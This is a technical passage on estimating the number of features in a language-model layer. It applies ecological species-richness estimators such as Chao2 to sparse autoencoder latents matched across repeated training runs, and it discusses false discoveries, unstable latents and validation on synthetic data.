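An estimator needs a table with one row for each feature and one column for each run, with a mark wherever a run found a feature. The row totals give $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and so on. Researchers seldom publish such a table. They more often report what share of one run's latents have a match in the other runs, but it is easy to convert one into the other. A feature that appears in $k$ of $T$ runs supplies $k$ latents in all. If each run has $F$ latents, and a share $s_k$ of them belong to features that appear in exactly $k$ runs, then

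$$Q_k = \frac{T F s_k}{k}$$

A blog post from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has almost enough data for this. The group trained three SAEs of 32,768 latents on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The first two runs shared 53% of their latents, and 35% of the latents in the first run had no match in either of the others. If every pair of runs shares 53% and every run has 35% to itself, then 41% of latents appear in all three runs and 24% in exactly two:

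| Runs that contain the feature | Share of each run's latents | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| One | 35% | 34,400 |
| Two | 24% | 11,800 |
| Three | 41% | 13,400 |

The three runs together contain about 59,600 features, and Chao2 gives a total of at least 93,000. The two-run formula gives only 61,800.

### Two runs compared with nine

The same group later extended the experiment to nine runs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). They pair latents one to one and count a pair as shared only if matching by reading direction and matching by writing direction both produce it, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. By this rule, two runs shared 42% of their latents. The blog post reported 53%, although the layer, width and matching rule appear to be the same, so the three-run table above is only a rough guide.

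The share of latents that appeared in only one run was 58% with two runs and about 35% with nine. Since the order of the runs is arbitrary, the share of latents that appear in only one of $k$ runs is also the share of the $k$-th run's latents that are new to the catalogue. These percentages therefore give the slope of a discovery curve. The second run added about 19,000 features and the ninth about 11,500. Because the additions shrank as the number of runs grew, the nine runs together must contain between 132,000 and 177,000 features.

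The two-run formula gives $32{,}768 / 0.42 \approx 78{,}000$ features. This is far fewer than were found across nine runs, because easily learned features inflate the overlap.

Paulo and Belrose also fitted a curve to the share of latents that appear in only one run. A power law that levels off above zero fitted much better than one that falls to zero. If a fixed share of every run's latents were new, however many runs came before, the discovery curve would eventually rise in a straight line. No finite set of features could produce that curve, so there would be no total to estimate. But the fit covers only two to nine runs, and over that range many features that each appear in one run out of several hundred would produce much the same curve.

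### Why two-run estimates disagree

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only about 30% of their latents. The two-run formula then gives a total of about 437,000 features. Leask and colleagues reported a 94% match rate between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width, but did not tie the rate to a particular width. If it applied to two dictionaries of 3,072 latents, the formula would give a total of about 3,270 features.

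Llama 3 8B is a much larger model than GPT-2 and may well have more features. The two studies also used different kinds of SAE and different matching rules. But 3,270 can't be the number of features in the GPT-2 layer, because Bussmann and Leask used the same threshold and collected 40,214 distinct latents from wider dictionaries of the same layer.

If the 94% match rate held at every width, the formula would give 817 features from dictionaries of 768 latents and about 104,600 from dictionaries of 98,304, always about 6% more than the width. The formula estimates how many different latents one training procedure would eventually produce, and each width is a different procedure. The figure of 437,000 is the same kind of estimate for one setup on Llama, and the nine-run experiment suggests that it is probably too low even for that setup.

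### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

In the largest experiment of this kind, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, June 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens of web text. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token, here 64.

One run served as the anchor. The reappearance probability of each of its latents was estimated as the share of the other 95 runs that had a latent whose writing direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. Several anchor latents could match the same latent in another run, but requiring one-to-one pairing gave nearly identical results.

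The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Just over half of the latents were stable, which means that they had a match in at least 91 of the other 95 runs. About a tenth were unstable, with a match in four runs or fewer. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for other kinds of SAE on the same layer:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
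|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
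| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a batch of tokens instead of to each token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work under several limits, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Letting more latents fire made TopK dictionaries less stable but had little effect on the stability of JumpReLU dictionaries.

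The shares are approximate. A separate comparison in the same paper gives 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable for TopK dictionaries of this width on the same layer. In that comparison, the effect of width differed between models. As the width grew from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share at layer 7 fell from 8.0% to 5.1% in GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in Pythia-160M. The number of unstable latents in GPT-2 still rose, from about 1,300 to 3,300.

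Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training text in the main setup from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With more text, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens.

### What one run's latents stand for

Dividing the width by the average reappearance probability gives a two-run estimate of about 21,800 features for the main setup. Horvitz-Thompson weighting gives a much larger total. It counts each latent in the anchor run as $1/p$ features, where $p$ is the latent's reappearance probability, estimated from the other 95 runs.

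The published shares allow a rough calculation for the main TopK setup and for the ReLU SAE with 62 active latents:

| Group | TopK latents in one run | Features they stand for | ReLU latents in one run | Features they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, if $p = 0.05$ | 1,606 | 32,000 | 49 | 980 |
| Unstable, if $p = 0.01$ | 1,606 | 160,000 | 49 | 4,900 |
| In between | 6,226 | 9,400 or more | 3,064 | 3,200 or more |
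| Stable | 8,552 | 8,600 to 9,000 | 13,271 | 13,300 to 14,000 |

For the TopK SAE, the total is at least 50,000 features if the unstable latents have a 5% chance of reappearing and at least 178,000 if they have a 1% chance. The unstable latents are a tenth of all latents but supply most of the estimate, and their value of $p$ is the hardest to measure. A latent with a 1% chance of reappearing has no match in any of 95 runs about 38% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance has no match about 91% of the time. If all the unstable latents were that rare, they would account for 1.6 million features.

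With the ReLU SAE, the unstable latents contribute about one thirty-third as much, although the network, layer and width are the same. The ReLU SAE explains less of the variance, and its results may look stable partly because it misses the same features in every run. This is unlikely to account for the whole difference, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 explain almost the same amount of variance (85.6% and 86.2%), yet the TopK SAE has nearly nine times the share of unstable latents. TopK training may also produce more latents that are alternative descriptions of the same activity, in which case counting each one as a feature inflates the total.

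### The pooled list

Gerasimov and colleagues also combined their runs into one list of unique features, using the procedure and 0.7 threshold that Bussmann and Leask had applied to dictionaries of different widths. Because these runs all had the same width, plotting the length of the list against the number of runs gives a real discovery curve. However, they wanted to build more reproducible SAEs and did not use the curve to estimate the total number of features.

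The published shares put a lower limit on the length of the list. The 96 runs contain about 154,000 unstable latents between them. Each has a match in at most four other runs, so if matches are consistent, at most five of these latents can belong to the same feature. There are therefore at least 30,800 unstable features. Adding the fewest possible features from the other two groups gives a minimum of about 49,000, more than twice the two-run estimate.

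The length of the list also gives evidence about $p$ for the unstable latents. If $p$ is 0.05, the 96 runs should have found almost all of the 32,000 unstable features, and the list could be as short as about 50,000 entries. If $p$ is 0.01, the runs should have found about 99,000 of the 160,000 unstable features, and the list should have at least 117,000 entries. The comparison is approximate because the order in which latents are added to the list can affect how many remain.

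A count limited to features that reappear often is more reliable. Gerasimov and colleagues filled a new dictionary with the 16,384 most reproducible features on the list. In the example they show, the least reproducible of these had a reappearance probability of about 0.3, so roughly 16,000 features turn up in at least three runs out of ten. Johndrow and colleagues recommend this kind of count.

### Training length and other causes of a low match rate

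A low match rate may only mean that the runs stopped too early. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* followed three runs on Pythia-70M from 50 million to a billion training tokens. With 64 latents active per token, stable latents rose from 15% to 76% of those it could classify as stable or unstable. With 256 active, hardly any latents were stable. Most never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable after a billion tokens.

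*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that, for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a close match in a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Applying the two-run formula to these shares would give estimated totals of 50 and about 3.4 times the SAE's width. The network was the same in both cases, so the fall in the estimate comes entirely from the SAE's training.

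Reconstruction error can level off long before the match rate does. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes runs with limited compute in which, once reconstruction error had leveled off, the decoder directions were hardly more alike across runs than a geometric baseline would predict. Estimates of the total number of features should therefore come from runs trained until the match rate itself levels off.

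Some studies report much higher agreement. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistency between runs should be a standard test of SAEs and show that TopK SAEs can reach a score of about 0.80 on language-model activations. On small artificial datasets, TopK SAEs also recovered the true features much better than ReLU SAEs (0.97 against 0.63) when given the correct number of features and the correct limit on active ones. This result favours TopK more than the GPT-2 comparison does, but nobody knows the correct settings for a real network.

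The score of 0.80 is also an average cosine between paired latents, so it can't replace the match rate in the two-run formula. If every pair had a cosine of 0.8, all would match at a threshold of 0.7, and the estimated total would equal the width. If three-quarters of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest 0.2, the average would still be 0.8, but the match rate would be 75% and the estimated total would be a third larger than the width.

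### Predicting which latents will reappear

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so it would help to estimate from a single run how likely a latent is to reappear. *Neighbor Crowding* tested six measurements that take little compute. The best predictor was how close a latent's writing direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

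Ranking by crowding correctly ordered a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent about 82% of the time. Ranking by how often each latent fires did so only 61% of the time, and using all six measurements together did so 87% of the time. A latent's rarity in the text therefore only weakly predicts its rarity across runs.

Two tests examined whether crowded latents seem stable simply because they have more nearby directions to match. The first checked whether matched latents fired on the same tokens. The typical correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next-closest latent in the other run. The second rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence, and no latent then passed the threshold of 0.7.

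These measurements could improve an estimate of the total, because some capture-recapture methods can adjust for traits such as crowding. The existing classifier isn't enough, since it separates stable from unstable latents and leaves out those in between. An estimator requires a probability for each latent, and small errors matter greatly when that probability is near zero.

### What repeated runs have in common

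When the text and settings are fixed, runs with different seeds give statistically independent results. The lower-bound argument then holds, but only for the features that this text and these settings can reveal. Similarly, an ecologist who surveys a forest 96 times, always by day, gets a good estimate of the number of species active by day but misses those active only at night.

The 96 runs on GPT-2 trained on the same text in the same order. So did the runs in the *Neighbor Crowding* study, which warns that a shared order probably makes latents from different runs easier to match. This would raise the match rate and make the estimated total too low. The dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained on different datasets agreed less than these runs did, although they used other models and widths. Training on new text may therefore reveal many features that a new seed does not.

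The training method could also make all 96 runs tend to miss the same rare features. Gerasimov and colleagues treated a latent as dead if it did not activate for more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 164,000 tokens. An extra term in the loss then pushed dead latents towards whatever the SAE was reconstructing badly. A latent for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would go that long without activating about 85% of the time, so the extra term could keep pulling it away from its feature.

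The unstable latents in these runs fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, so they were not especially rare in the text. The features that Olah described as dark matter, such as those for individual coffee shops, would be thousands of times rarer. A species estimate based on these runs therefore concerns features that are hard to learn reliably, and would provide little information about features that are rare in the text.

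The SAEs in a published collection may not be independent training runs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. When these SAEs learn similar features, the similarity might come from the shared seed rather than from the network.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, considered two ways of combining SAEs from different training runs, which illustrate the choice facing someone estimating the number of features. In naive bagging, the SAEs differ only in their starting weights, whereas ordinary bagging also draws a new sample of the data for each model. Gadgil and colleagues kept the data fixed to isolate the effect of the starting weights, and because resampling such large datasets would take too much memory and storage. In boosting, each new SAE trains on the part of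 the activations that the earlier ones failed to reconstruct.

Boosting should find missing features faster, but it breaks Chao2's assumption that a given feature's chance of being found stays the same across runs. For an estimate, it would be better to give each run a new seed and a fresh sample of text from the same source. A few extra runs on the same text would show how much the match rate depends on sharing text.

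### Reading more text with one dictionary

The remaining kind of discovery curve requires no further training. A researcher runs more text through the network and counts how many latents in a finished dictionary have fired at least once.

The curve can show how many seemingly dead latents just fire rarely, but it cannot rise above the dictionary's width. For the widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, more text could at most triple the count of 11.7 million live latents, even if the network had billions of features.

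This known ceiling has one advantage. Ordinary surveys give only a lower bound on the number of unseen species, but here the number of silent latents is also an upper bound. The *Neighbor Crowding* study gives enough figures for an illustration. Its dictionaries had 8,192 latents, and these are the counts after a billion training tokens:

| Active latents per token | Never fired | Fired, but fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens |
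|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14 | 207 |
| 128 | 115 | 753 |
| 256 | 5,677 | 762 |

Suppose all the counts in the last row come from the same 1.31 million tokens, and the number of latents that fired exactly $k$ times is proportional to $1/k$. Then about 147 latents fired once and 74 fired twice. Chao1 estimates that at least $147^2 / (2 \times 74) \approx 146$ of the silent latents would eventually fire. The true number lies between about 146 and 5,677. Under the same assumptions, the Good-Toulmin formula predicts that about 100 of them would fire in another 1.31 million tokens, which would be easy to check.

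An actual estimate should use the real counts and treat documents, not tokens, as the sampling units. A latent for an unusual surname might fire 30 times in one biography and nowhere else. It would seem fairly common if we counted tokens, but it should be a singleton because it occurs in only one document. With documents as the units, Chao2 is the appropriate formula, provided the documents are a random sample of the text the claim is meant to cover.

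To have a 95% chance of seeing a latent fire at least once, you need about three times as many tokens as the average gap between its firings. For a rare latent that fires once in a billion tokens, that is 3 billion tokens. The kind of text also matters, since a latent for medical abbreviations may not fire on any amount of fiction.

A curve of this kind can flatten even if the dictionary lacks most of the network's features. All the latents in a dictionary of 768 could easily fire within a few million tokens, and the curve would be perfectly flat after that.

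## Checking the estimate for false discoveries

A discovery curve can flatten even though the search has missed some features, and it can rise because of latents that match nothing in the network. Estimating the total therefore requires knowing how many discoveries are false and which real features the search consistently misses.

### Curves that rise while the true number stays the same

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov et al., 2024) constructs data that a large dictionary fits better than the correct small one. The artificial activations form two round clouds in a 100-dimensional space, centred 2 units from the origin on opposite sides. The natural description has two latents, one pointing at each centre. An SAE with two latents learns roughly this description if the sparsity penalty is in the right range.

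They compared the best two-latent SAE of this kind with an SAE of 1,000 latents, each pointing at a random point from the clouds. The larger SAE had the lower loss at every penalty they tried, up to the point where the two-latent SAE hardly ever fired. The larger SAE was not trained, so a shortage of training data can't explain this. When they trained SAEs with many latents on such data, those SAEs also used many latents.

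The reason is that most of an activation's squared length is noise. The average is 104, of which 100 comes from scatter around the centre and 4 from the centre itself. The two-latent SAE can account for about 5 of the 104. Among 1,000 random directions, the one closest to a given activation typically accounts for about 10. A discovery curve for these data would therefore climb as the dictionary grew, even though there are only two clouds.

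Extra latents can appear without any noise. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) considers two features, A and B, that are each either on or off. An SAE can give each feature its own latent, or learn three latents that never fire together, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version always has fewer latents active on average, so a sparsity penalty can favour it.

The paper instead proposes choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the data. Suppose two features are each on for 10% of tokens, independently of each other, and we record separately whether each latent is on. Two latents, one per feature, take about 0.94 bits per token. Three latents, one for each feature alone and one for both together, take about 0.95, so the rule would keep two. If the features are on together for 9% of tokens and each is on alone for 1%, two latents still take 0.94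 bits but three take only 0.60, so the rule would accept a latent for "both". The rule limits needless splitting, but the network may not use the shortest description.

### The coastline test

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) asked whether the measured number of features grows as dictionaries get larger, just as the measured length of a coastline grows as the ruler gets shorter. The coastline measures longer because a short ruler follows smaller bays.

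Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks, in which the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of four bits are 1. Such simple tasks need few features. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on the networks' activations. With a penalty weight of at least 0.1, the feature count levelled off as the number of latents increased. At 0.01 it kept growing over the whole range, which they attribute to the SAE splitting single features into spurious parts. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

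This is encouraging, but the count in question is not a simple tally of latents. If $p_i$ is the share of all activation that belongs to latent $i$, the number of "effective features" is

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

If 100 latents have equal shares of the activation, $F = 100$. Adding 1,000 rare latents that together make up 1% of the activation raises $F$ only to about 108. $F$ can therefore level off while the number of rare latents is still growing. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents fired, but $F$ was 5,600.

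The researchers could recognize splitting because they knew roughly how much structure the tasks contained. In a large language model, growth under a weak penalty could be splitting or real discovery, and a plateau under a strong penalty could mean the SAE has stopped learning rare features. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical settings rather than relying on absolute counts.

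### Why false singletons do the most damage

The effect of a false feature on Chao2 depends on how many runs it appears in. The table shows what happens when 1,000 false features enter the ten-run example, where the original estimate was 24,050:

| Runs in which each false feature appears | Features found | Estimated missing | Chao2 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false features | 20,000 | 4,050 | 24,050 |
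| One | 21,000 | 7,200 | 28,200 |
| Two | 21,000 | 2,025 | 23,025 |
| Three or more | 21,000 | 4,050 | 25,050 |

False singletons raise the Chao2 estimate in two ways. They add to the number of features found, and they increase the estimated number of unseen features, which grows with the square of the number of singletons. False doubletons lower the estimate because they make rare features look easier to find again.

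One thousand false singletons in ten runs is 100 per run, less than 1% of each dictionary, but they raise the estimate by 17%. Real features can also produce false singletons. If a feature appears in all ten runs but its latent in one run falls just short of the matching threshold, the table of finds lists it as two features, one found in nine runs and the other in one.

Microbial ecologists met this problem when they began to identify bacteria by sequencing DNA. A single sequencing error can make a known species look like a new one that occurs only once. Allen, Bayles and colleagues (2016), in *Pipeline for amplifying and analyzing amplicons of the V1–V3 region*, measured the effect with a mixture of known microbes that should have yielded 20 kinds. These are the averages over 12 samples:

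| Sequences included | Kinds observed | Chao estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 734 | 21,676 |
| All except singletons | 28 | 41 |
| All except singletons and doubletons | 22 | 23 |

The estimator gave a count of more than 20,000 kinds when there were really 20. Deleting the rarest sequences worked well here because there were few real kinds and most of them appeared many times.

Deleting the singletons would not work for a feature survey. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, point out that Chao1 and ACE are meaningless without singletons, because they use the singletons to infer how many species are missing. In the ten-run example, deleting the singletons would leave 17,000 features and an estimate that none are missing. Deng and colleagues also consider the estimators highly questionable when the singletons are kept, because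 so many of them are errors.

Deleting singletons may not remove most of the errors. In tests on known communities, *Handling of spurious sequences affects the outcome of high-throughput 16S rRNA gene* found that about 50% to 80% of the remaining taxa were spurious after a common procedure that includes removing singletons. Discarding all taxa that made up less than 0.25% of a sample removed most of the spurious ones. A similar cut-off for features would also remove the rare features that the estimate is meant to cover.

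### Correcting the number of singletons

Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, replace the observed singletons with a number calculated from the species found two, three and four times:

$$\hat{f}_1 = \frac{2f_2^2}{3f_3} + 2f_2\left(\frac{f_2}{3f_3} - \frac{f_3}{4f_4}\right)$$

This uses the same reasoning as Chao1, which puts a lower bound on the number of species never found from the numbers of singletons and doubletons. Here the numbers of doubletons and of species found three times give a lower bound on the number of true singletons, and the term in brackets corrects for part of the shortfall.

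One of their samples, of viral DNA from pig faeces, had 8,025 singletons, 605 doubletons, 129 kinds found three times and 41 found four times. The formula estimates that the true singleton count is 2,831, which lowers the Chao1 estimate from 62,057 kinds to 10,261. Nobody knows the true number of kinds in that sample. In simulations with 2,000 species and a 10% error rate, the corrected singleton count was usually close to the true one, but it was too low when the sample was small and the species differed greatly in abundance.

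The formula is for large samples of individuals, so it needs adapting for a handful of training runs. The lower bound on the singletons carries over as

$$Q_1 \ge \frac{2(T-2)}{3(T-1)}\,\frac{Q_2^2}{Q_3}$$

where the counts stand for their expected values. Suppose that 200 features in the ten-run example appear in exactly three runs. The bound is then about 2,960 singletons, close to the 3,000 real ones. Using it in place of the 4,000 observed singletons brings the estimate down from 28,200 to about 23,900.

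However, the correction is sensitive to $Q_3$. If 400 features appeared in exactly three runs, the bound would be about 1,480 singletons and the estimate about 19,500, lower than the number of real features already found. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* applied the original formula to insect surveys and had to modify it because sparse data could give negative values.

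The correction also assumes that false discoveries rarely recur. This is reasonable for random sequencing errors, but an SAE can make the same mistake in every run. If a latent for "blue square" lowers the loss, training may find it regardless of the random seed. It would look like a common, stable feature, and no adjustment to the singleton count would remove it.

A singleton count that keeps rising as the sample grows is a warning sign of false discoveries, and checking for it needs no formula. In Chiu and Chao's simulations, the number of true singletons eventually fell as more of them were found again, but with sequencing errors the count kept rising. In the nine-run experiment by Paulo and Belrose, the shares of unmatched latents imply about 38,000 singletons after two runs and 103,000 after nine. False discoveries would produce this rise, but so would real features that are hard to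 find. If a feature has a 1% chance of appearing in each run, the chance that it has appeared exactly once grows until about 100 runs.

### Whether unstable latents are rare features or artefacts

Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 runs on GPT-2 give the best evidence on what singletons and near-singletons represent. About a tenth of the latents in their main setup were unstable, but these accounted for most of the estimated total.

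Unstable latents matter less to the network's output than stable ones. The researchers deleted some stable latents from the reconstruction, and separately deleted four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower frequency. Deleting the unstable latents still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions.

A language model also described the two groups differently. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Typical unstable latents responded to words starting with "Tor" or "Div". These could still be real features, since GPT-2 processes text as fragments of words and may well represent spelling. A weak effect on the output doesn't show that a latent is a false discovery either, because a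 rare and minor feature would also have a weak effect.

There is also evidence that the unstable latents are not random. Their directions fill a smaller part of the activation space than those of stable latents, and this region is similar from run to run. The region's main directions in one run account for the unstable latents of another run almost as well as the other run's own main directions do. The runs seem to find similar regions but divide them into different latents.

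To test whether this could happen with real features, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Eight features were active at a time. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, and they matched the true directions poorly.

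All 20 of those features exist, so an unstable latent can be a sign of a real feature. But counting each unstable latent as a rare feature makes the estimate too high. If a run has one latent for each of the 100 true features, Horvitz-Thompson weighting counts the 80 stable latents once each and the 20 unstable ones four times each, which gives an estimated total of 160. The researchers could partly recover the true directions by grouping activations after subtracting the well-identified features, but they needed to know how many features to look for.

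The resemblance to GPT-2 is limited because the 20 artificial features share two dimensions, whereas the unstable latents in GPT-2 fill about 450 to 500 of 768 by the study's measure. A space that large has room for very many distinct directions, so agreement on the region is little evidence of how many features it holds. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their artificial data show one way instability can arise and do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

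Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to report the estimate with and without the unstable latents. For the main GPT-2 setup, the estimate is at least about 18,000 features without them and at least 50,000 with them.

### A control with an untrained network

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing but whose activations still depend on its input text. Across a wide range of matching thresholds, the share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable.

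An estimator would therefore give the untrained network a larger total than the trained one. If ten runs of 16,384 latents had no matches at all, the version of Chao2 for surveys without doubletons would return about 12 billion features. Every published estimate should include the untrained network's total as a control. If the trained network's total isn't clearly different, it reflects the procedure and not what the network has learned. Subtracting one total from the other would not correct for false finds, because the two networks may produce them at different rates.

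Descriptions of latents are a poor substitute for the control, because a latent can have a convincing description without being a feature of the network. SAEs trained on the random network could still score highly on a test in which a language model described each latent and then used the description to predict where the latent fired. Shi and colleagues cite a similar result from Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

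### Errors that hide real features

Absorption can lower the feature count as well as raise it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a general latent affected by absorption can cover fewer cases over time. If more specific latents take over every case, the general feature disappears from the dictionary and isn't counted. If the cases it misses differ between runs, a matching rule based on activity may count the same general feature several times.

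SAEs can also merge features that often occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves this for an SAE that allows fewer active latents than the data require. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and an SAE can use only one latent at a time. When both features are active, a latent for A alone leaves B unexplained, so the squared error is 1.

Now tilt the latent for A towards B by an angle $\theta$, and keep the latent for B as it is. With $P_A$ as the share of inputs on which only A is active and $P_{AB}$ as the share on which both are, the average error is

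$$P_A \sin^2\theta + P_{AB}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A small tilt always helps, because the second term falls in proportion to $\theta$ while the first grows only in proportion to $\theta^2$. The best tilt satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2P_{AB}/P_A$. If A occurs alone ten times as often as with B, the tilt is about 6 degrees and would hardly affect matching. If A almost always occurs with B, the tilt approaches 45 degrees. The merged latent then has a cosine of about 0.71 with both features, so at the usual threshold of 0.7 it could match either one.

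The same thing happens when a dictionary is too narrow to give each of two correlated features its own latent. All the runs may learn the same merged latent, which makes it look like one very stable feature. Neither real feature appears on the list, and there are no singletons to indicate that they were missed.

Strong features can also hide weak ones. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, after which GPT-2 should predict the other. They trained SAEs with up to 8,192 latents on a part of the network that holds information about both names, although their own labelled description needed only about 500 features. The SAEs often found a latent for each of the 216 names as the one GPT-2 should predict next, but they never found latents for more than 22 of them as the repeated name.

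The features for the repeated names were only somewhat weaker. When the researchers weakened the features for the other name, the SAEs found more of those for the repeated names. They called this occlusion and reproduced it with artificial data, although the effect faded there when they accepted looser matches between latents and features.

Occlusion is a bigger problem for an estimator than rarity, because a rare feature sometimes turns up once and adds to the singleton count. If training misses the same 194 names in every run, the survey contains no evidence of them.

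### Testing the procedure on data with a known answer

The most direct check is to run the whole procedure on artificial activations for which the number of features, $N$, is known:

1. Choose $N$ feature directions and give them unequal frequencies, including many rare ones. Make some features occur together, some depend on others and some share a small subspace, since each of these can mislead an SAE.
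2. Add noise, and match the dimension and the typical number of active features to the real layer as closely as possible.
3. Train SAEs with several seeds at widths well below $N$, near it and well above it, using the settings planned for the real network.
4. Apply the same matching rule and estimator, without using the true directions.
5. Compare the estimate with $N$. Then use the true directions to count the false latents and the features that every run missed.
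6. Repeat with a different $N$. If the estimate hardly changes, it is measuring something else, such as the width of the dictionary.

Testing dictionary widths both below and above $N$ checks for different weaknesses in the estimator. Narrow dictionaries may all learn the same common features, which would keep the estimate close to the width regardless of the true number of features. Wide dictionaries have spare latents that can die, split features or fit noise. An estimator that was roughly right on both sides of $N$ would deserve some trust on a real network, where we don't know whether a dictionary is narrower or wider than $N$.

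Existing studies cover only parts of this procedure. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) placed 500, 1,000 or 5,000 known features in a 1,000-dimensional space and trained SAEs with up to 10,000 latents. They recorded which latents fired for each of two features alone and checked whether the same latents fired when both were present, but they did not count how many features the SAEs recovered.

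Agreement was poor when the SAE had far fewer latents than there were features. It improved sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features, and stayed high beyond it. With 5,000 features, though, agreement was already high for some SAEs with fewer than 5,000 latents. Taking the improvement as a sign that the SAE was wide enough would therefore have led to an underestimate of the number of features.

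High agreement also doesn't show that an SAE has found the individual features, because agreement would be perfect if the same latents fired for every input. The set-up makes recovery unusually hard too. Each feature was active 20% of the time, so about 1,000 of the 5,000 features were active at once in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Superposition relies on much sparser activity than this. The test inputs had only one or two active features.

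In a more realistic version, Bolik and colleagues took 500, 1,500 or 2,500 directions from a dictionary for a small Gemma 3 model and placed them in 640 dimensions. Agreement was sometimes high in very narrow SAEs, fell at a width of around 200, and recovered in wider ones. The dip deepened as the number of features grew. They warn that the high scores at narrow widths may arise because many inputs collapse onto the same few latents.

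Bereska and colleagues tested their measure on 100 small networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, with varying amounts of superposition. Estimates from SAEs with 40 latents correlated at 0.94 with reference values they calculated from the networks' weights. The correlation fell when very large dictionaries allowed features to split. A high correlation means that the measure ranks networks correctly, but estimates that were always three times too high could have the same correlation.

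Tests on artificial data can only reveal problems that someone thought to include. In the 100-feature example, putting a fifth of the features in one plane inflated the estimated total by 60%. A procedure that works on independent, well-separated features may still fail on a language model.

A useful compromise would be to plant known features in real activations. Allen and colleagues processed their known mixture on the same plates as hundreds of experimental samples, so both went through the same steps. A researcher could add a few hundred new directions to a network's activations, each at a chosen frequency and strength, and count how many runs find each one. If the runs usually find planted features that occur once in 10,000 tokens but never find those that occur once in a million, the estimate should not be applied to features as rare as the second group. Planted features would probably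 be easier to find than natural ones of the same frequency, since they would not be correlated with anything in the text.

### False-discovery control with knockoffs

In 2015, Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced a general statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries in a list. For each candidate variable, the researcher creates a fake copy called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other variables but no link of its own to the outcome. The researcher then compares how well each variable and its knockoff predict the outcome.

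Suppose the variables are latents and the outcome is whether a text discusses medicine. Let $W_j$ be the importance of latent $j$ for predicting the outcome minus the importance of its knockoff. If the latent tells us nothing beyond what the others do, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. The method accepts every latent with $W_j \ge t$, for the smallest threshold $t$ at which

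$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

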